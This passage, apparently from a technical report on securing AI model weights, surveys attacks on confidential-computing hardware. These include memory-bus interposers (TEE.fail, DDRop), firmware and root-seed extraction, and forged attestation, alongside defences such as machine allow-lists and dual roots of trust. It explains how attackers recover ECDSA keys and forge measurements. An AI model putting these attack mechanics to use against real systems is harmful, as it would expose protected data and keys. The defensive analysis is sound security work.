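`stored value = Encrypt(VM's key, address, data)`

Nothing in the formula changes from one write to the next, so the same data at the same address always produces the same stored value, as *TEE Anchor* explains. This is called **deterministic** encryption, and it helps an attacker in two ways.

An attacker who can watch the encrypted memory can recognise repeated values. If a program keeps writing either 0 or 1 to one address, the attacker sees only two encrypted values there and can tell whenever the data changes back. If the attacker can also make the program write data they already know, they learn which encrypted value stands for which data.

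The attacker can also restore old data. The encryption lacks **freshness**, meaning that the processor can't check whether a stored value is the latest one written to that address, and an old value still decrypts correctly. SEV-SNP's ownership table stops the host's software from putting an old page back, but it can't stop a device wired between the processor and the memory from doing so.

Intel's SGX for personal computers encrypted memory using a value that changed with every write. Intel has discontinued this version of SGX, partly for performance reasons. Later designs used weaker encryption so that they could protect much more memory, according to *When Memory Lies*, a talk about the BadRAM attack.

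### From BadRAM to TEE.fail

A memory module contains a small chip that reports the module's capacity to the computer. *Insecure Despite Proven Updated* (Shen and Qin, 2026) describes how the BadRAM attack altered this chip so that the module reported twice its real size. Two addresses then led to the same physical memory, and an attacker could use one to get around the protection on the other. CyberInsider reports that AMD responded with firmware that checks the modules during start-up.

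The next attacks used an **interposer**, a small circuit board that sits between a memory module and its socket. Battering RAM's interposer behaves normally during the start-up check and begins redirecting addresses afterwards, so it defeats AMD's fix. The interposers in WireTap and TEE.fail only read the traffic. In the table, DDR4 is the previous generation of server memory and DDR5 is the current one.

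| Attack | Hardware attacked | Access and equipment | What the researchers obtained | Vendors' reply |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BadRAM, late 2024 | Mainly AMD SEV-SNP | An altered memory module, about $10 | Access to protected memory, and a way around attestation | AMD issued firmware updates |
| Battering RAM, autumn 2025 | Intel SGX and AMD SEV-SNP, with DDR4 | Brief access to the motherboard, about $50 | Read and write access to SGX memory, SGX's provisioning key, and a way around SEV-SNP attestation | Out of scope. AMD planned no fix |
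| WireTap, autumn 2025 | Intel SGX, with DDR4 | Physical access, under $1,000 | SGX's attestation key | Out of scope |
| TEE.fail, 28 October 2025 | Intel SGX and TDX and AMD SEV-SNP, with DDR5 | Physical access and control of the host's kernel, under $1,000 | Keys from TDX and SEV-SNP, including some attestation keys | Out of scope. AMD planned no fix |

The Battering RAM results come from the researchers' abstract, which cysecstream (2026) reposted, and from Intel (2025). KU Leuven, where part of the team works, puts the cost of the attack at under 50 euros. That figure covers parts but not skilled labour, yet it is far below the roughly $170,000 that earlier work gave as the cost of watching a memory bus.

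TEE.fail did the most damage to attestation. Some of the stolen attestation keys came from fully updated machines that Intel's own checks rated as trusted, according to the researchers' statement in The Hacker News (2025). Schneier (2025) reports in *New Attacks Against Secure Enclaves* that the attack takes three minutes.

Deterministic encryption can give away a signing key because of how common signatures work. In ECDSA, the signer chooses a new secret number *k* for each signature. If *h* is the hash of the message, *d* the private key and *n* a fixed public number, the signature consists of a value *r*, calculated from *k*, and

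`s = (h + r·d) / k   (mod n)`

Anyone who learns *k* for a single signature can rearrange this to find the private key:

`d = (s·k − h) / r   (mod n)`

The TEE.fail team recovered these one-time numbers by matching encrypted values to known data, according to Cybersecurity Help's *TEE.Fail attack exposes secrets in Intel and AMD secure enclaves*. Code that hides its timing gives no protection, because the numbers leak from memory.

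Where the processor keeps its attestation key also matters. *TEE Anchor* notes that SGX and TDX keep their attestation keys in main memory, where an interposer can reach them. AMD uses a separate security processor to sign SEV-SNP reports, and Shen and Qin describe TEE.fail's result on AMD as leaking data from VMs.

### A genuine GPU report beside a forged processor report

The TEE.fail team also passed NVIDIA's attestation while running GPU programs without any TEE protection. SecurityWeek's *New Attack Targets DDR5 Memory to Steal Keys* also covers this result. The team didn't have to break the GPU, because NVIDIA's design relies on the confidential VM to check that the GPU in the report is the one the VM is using, and a forged processor report can describe a VM that doesn't exist.

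In the hospital example, the attacker could pair a false TDX report with a genuine report from a GPU rented for an hour, then decrypt the weights in ordinary memory.

### Writes that never arrive

TEE.fail could only read DDR5 memory. *DDRop* (De Meulemeester, Gloor and colleagues, 2026) presents a board that drops chosen writes, so the processor keeps using old data. The board's parts cost $159, and someone can install it in minutes. It runs at the memory's normal speed, whereas earlier DDR5 interposers had to slow the memory down.

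On TDX, trusted firmware keeps encrypted tables that record which physical memory each VM may use. The researchers discarded the writes that should have cleared a new table, so their own entries stayed in it. Their VM could then reach any physical address.

They used this in two ways:

- **Reading another VM.** They corrupted a victim VM's settings until its debug mode came on, which had a 50% chance of happening at each attempt. They then copied its memory in readable form and restored the settings, leaving its attestation status unchanged.
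- **Forging a measurement.** They overwrote the launch measurement of a VM they controlled with that of a trusted one. The TDX Module then returned a valid report for a VM that could contain any backdoor they liked.

TDX's optional mode with stronger integrity checks blocks the first attack but not the second, because in the second the attacker alters records encrypted under his own VM's key. The second attack also doesn't involve stealing a signing key. The KMS receives evidence of a genuine key, an up-to-date machine and an approved measurement, and only the measurement is false.

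DDRop also interferes with VMs on AMD's SEV-SNP, but the team demonstrated forging evidence only on TDX. They have published the board's design and firmware, so others can build one without repeating the research.

### Attacks that need no access to the machine room

In November 2026, researchers disclosed two attacks on SEV-SNP that need no interposer. The Hacker News' *New Mior and Skyfall Attacks Let Rogue Cloud Hosts Steal Secrets* (2026) describes both.

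Mior, from ETH Zurich, interferes with the ownership table while AMD's security processor is setting it up. The team redirected the security processor's writes into a graphics card's memory, which left part of the real table uninitialised. The hypervisor could then change the table's protections and read and write a VM's memory. The attack worked in all 1,000 attempts. In a second test, the researchers gave a malicious VM the measurement of a harmless one, and AMD's hardware signed the false report.

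An attacker needs control of the hypervisor, the machine's start-up firmware and a device such as a graphics card, all of which a dishonest provider controls. The team tested one recent processor, an EPYC 9135, and believes two earlier generations may also be affected.

Skyfall, an attack from ETH Zurich and Google, can read data but not change it. It recovers parts of a VM's state left in the processor's cache after the hypervisor deliberately makes the VM fail to start. The team obtained a disk-encryption key from a test VM, though they had altered its kernel to pause while the key was in the processor's registers. They argue that a real attacker could instead use an existing technique to step through the VM until the key is in the registers.

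Mior is the latest of several attacks on how SEV-SNP starts up. Other software attacks exploit different gaps:

- Schlüter, Wech and Shinde (2025), in *Heracles*, used repeated encrypted values to recover kernel memory, cryptographic keys and passwords from SEV-SNP VMs.
- Zhang, Hornetz and colleagues, in *StackWarp*, manipulated part of the processor that tracks a program's position in memory. They could corrupt a VM's data or redirect its execution.
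- Takekoshi and colleagues, whose work Shen and Qin summarise, inserted code into a VM's kernel through configuration tables that the host supplies. The launch measurement doesn't cover those tables, so the report still looks right.
- TDXRay traces which parts of memory a TDX VM uses, as AMD's *TDXRay* describes. AMD considers such techniques known and outside the scope of its own protection.

Some of this research has targeted AI directly. HyperTheft extracted model weights by watching encrypted memory, according to a timeline on the blog Unmitigated Risk, and the 2025 paper *CipherSteal* recovered a neural network's inputs the same way. AMD's newer processors can stop the hypervisor from reading encrypted memory, but TEE.fail read the same encrypted values from the memory bus, and Mior worked with the feature switched on.

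### A root seed that survives every update

AMD ties each report key to the firmware version through a chain of hashes:

`seed[v − 1] = Hash(seed[v])`

The chain starts from a secret root at version 255 and runs downwards, so anyone who has the root can compute the seed for every version, including those AMD hasn't released yet.

Shen and Qin extracted that root from an EPYC 7413, one of AMD's first processors with SEV-SNP, using only software. They loaded old firmware and exploited a flaw that AMD had disclosed in 2021, which let them run their own code on the security processor. The hardware still stopped them from reading the fuses that hold the root, but it didn't stop them from changing the fuses. They could work out the root's value by observing the effect of their changes.

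AMD's *MilanLaunchy Firmware Loader* calls the first step a legacy attack that newer firmware prevents. AMD also told the researchers that the second step needed no action, because it depends on the first. That response is inadequate because the attacker can choose the firmware. SEV-SNP is supposed to protect customers from a dishonest host, but such a host can reinstall the old version, take the root, and sign reports that claim the newest version, so a minimum version in the KMS's policy doesn't stop the attack. For valuable weights, the safer policy is to refuse this generation of processors.

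Shen and Qin suggest including a hash of the firmware in the derivation, as DICE does, so that malicious firmware would receive different keys. But AMD could then no longer issue several builds under one version number or let newer firmware recover older keys. The hash also wouldn't stop someone who had extracted the root itself, since they could include any hash in the derivation.

Other researchers had obtained the same secrets with **fault attacks**, which disturb a chip at a chosen moment to cause an error. In 2021, Buhren and colleagues varied the voltage to make AMD's security processor accept firmware without a valid signature, and extracted its keys on three generations of chips. A later team applied similar techniques to the TPM built into AMD's consumer processors.

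The counters that detect old data can fail too. *Hello Again* (2026) describes an interposer on the flash chip that stores a computer's security state. Intel and AMD machines use a counter in that chip to detect when someone restores an old copy. The researchers could defeat this check on AMD systems even if the flash chip had no flaw. They demonstrated the attack on a laptop mainboard, so the result doesn't carry over directly to servers. But a KMS that relies on such a counter to reject an outdated policy would have the same kind of weakness.

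### Trusting the provider's hands but not its software

AMD responded to TEE.fail, in *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025), by saying it planned no mitigations because physical attacks are out of scope for SEV-SNP. Intel's *TEE.fail* (2025) left an earlier statement to the same effect unchanged. Neither company had promised to protect against physical attacks, and Keysight's *Security Highlight* (2025) notes that the threat models for confidential computing have always excluded them.

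The physical attacker excluded from the SEV-SNP threat model might be the cloud provider itself. Asad and colleagues point out that in most clouds, one company both owns the machines and runs the hypervisor. The threat model treats that company as trusted in the first role but not in the second, so it covers a dishonest administrator who attacks through the hypervisor but not one who opens the server.

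De Meulemeester and colleagues list three ways to get the brief access that DDRop needs. A technician or contractor could install the interposer, someone could plant it during the server's delivery, or a government could compel the provider to allow it. An AI company whose weights interest a foreign state has to take all three seriously. RAND's conditions for SL4 include resistance to physical attack, and the draft SL5 standard assumes an attacker with far more money than the teams who built these boards.

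Vendors exclude physical attacks and reasonably argue that no processor can resist everyone who opens the machine. But the exclusion is harder to accept because an attacker doesn't have to enter the customer's data centre. He can forge attestation evidence by opening a server of his own, unless the verifier checks which server signed it.

The boundary is also less firm than the statements suggest. AMD's *SEV Firmware Arbitrary Code Execution* describes a flaw that AMD fixed despite placing it outside its threat model. To defend against physical attacks, Intel has proposed a way to prove who owns a machine.

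### Updates, new keys and revocation

Updates work best against software flaws. In one case, malicious microcode (the processor's lowest-level instructions) could get past AMD's signature check. AMD supplied a fix, and a VM's attestation report shows whether it is installed, so a KMS can refuse machines that lack it.

But updates take time to arrive. AMD listed its first fixes for Mior and Skyfall in August 2026, but planned to give server makers the platform firmware only in November and December. The server makers then have to release it, and the providers have to install it.

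An update can also give a processor a new attestation key, but it can't change how the processor encrypts memory, so an attacker with an interposer can extract the new key too.

Revocation works only if someone knows which chip's key was stolen. A passive interposer doesn't change the machine's software, and an attacker working on his own server has no reason to report the theft. Even after the theft is discovered, the chip maker may take time to publish the revocation. *TEE Anchor* therefore proposes that the organisation running the machines keep its own revocation list.

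If a flaw affects every processor of one type, verifiers can stop accepting that type. This is effective, but the company may suddenly lose much of its computing capacity.

### Proving where a machine is

Every server processor with these features has a unique identifier, which appears in its report or in the chip maker's certificate. In *TEE Anchor*, the organisation that runs the machines signs a certificate for each identifier. After the usual attestation checks, the verifier confirms that the identifier has such a certificate.

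Checking the chip against a list of approved chips stops an attacker who uses his own server. He can forge measurements, but the chip maker's certificate ties his stolen key to his chip, which isn't on the list. In a prototype, this extra check took about 5 milliseconds on TDX.

Similar schemes differ in who can use them and what they cost:

| Scheme | How it identifies the machine | Main limit |
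|---|---|---|
| TEE Anchor | The organisation certifies each processor's identifier | Relies on that organisation's guards and suppliers |
| Intel's Platform Ownership Endorsements | The owner certifies an Intel identifier | Intel processors only |
| AMD's VLEK | AMD issues a signing key tied to a registered cloud provider | AMD processors, and in principle cloud providers only |
| Data Center Execution Assurance | The provider certifies a TPM linked to the VM's report | A TPM signature takes roughly 300 to 550 ms |
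| Proof of Cloud Alliance | Members inspect machines and vote on a shared register | Slow and costly to add a machine |

Shen and Qin note that the provider delivers AMD's VLEK to the chip under the protection of the ordinary report key, so the VLEK is no more secure than that key.

All five depend on keeping attackers away from the approved machines. They turn a weakness that anyone could exploit at home into one that requires entry to a particular building. This is a large improvement against criminals, but it adds little against an insider or a government with authority over the provider. Guards would also have to look for a board that someone can fit in minutes and that, in DDRop's case, doesn't slow the machine.

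### Freshness, and a second root of trust

Better memory encryption would address the cause by making repeated data look different and letting the processor detect old values. The processor would have to store extra information for each piece of memory and check it on every read, which slows memory access and takes up space. *TEE Anchor* judges that waiting for such hardware isn't realistic as of 2026. TDX's optional integrity mode is available now and worth switching on, though DDRop could still forge a measurement with it enabled.

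Another approach is to require evidence from two independent roots of trust, as Apple does for sensitive components on Google's machines. Two signatures alone aren't enough. TEE.fail passed a check that involved both Intel and NVIDIA because the genuine GPU report could come from any machine. Both pieces of evidence must cover the same machine and the same connection, and the second root must not rely on the first to establish what is running. The two roots should also keep their keys in different hardware, so that one interposer can't reach both.

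*TEE Anchor* objects to using a TPM as the second root because TPMs have flaws of their own. One earlier attack, TPM-Fail, needed no physical access. These flaws are a good reason not to rely on a TPM alone to prove a machine's location. The objection is weaker when the KMS requires both roots, since an attacker who breaks the TPM must still forge the processor's report. Requiring both takes more time and reduces reliability, because a fault in either root blocks the release of the key.

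### What separate keys can still contain

The table below applies these attacks to the hospital example. Its entries are based on how the keys work, not on tests of a complete system.

| Failure | What the attacker can obtain | What stays protected |
|---|---|---|
| A connection key leaks from one VM | Traffic on connections that use the key, and the chance to impersonate that VM | The other VMs' keys, and the weights if that VM doesn't hold them |
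| The host can read VM memory, as with Mior | Every secret in use on that machine, one VM after another | Models and customer data whose keys are only on other machines |
| One chip's attestation key leaks, or the chip signs a false measurement | Every key that the KMS releases on that chip's evidence | Keys that also require a listed machine or a second root |
| One chip's root seed leaks | The same, for any firmware version | The same, but an update no longer helps |
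| A chip maker's certificate-signing key leaks | Keys for any number of invented chips, including copies of listed ones | Keys that also require another maker's evidence |

Separate keys limit the theft to one VM or one machine in the first two rows, but not in the last three. In those, the attacker requests each key in turn from the KMS and presents the evidence it requires, so he never has to break into the layers that hold the keys.

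The company can still make those requests harder to hide. It knows when it starts a server, so the KMS could refuse to release a weight key unless the company's deployment system, running on separate machines, had announced the start in advance. A forger would then have to break into that system too, or wait for a real start and send a request before the real server does. In the second case the real server would fail to load its model, and somebody would probably investigate.
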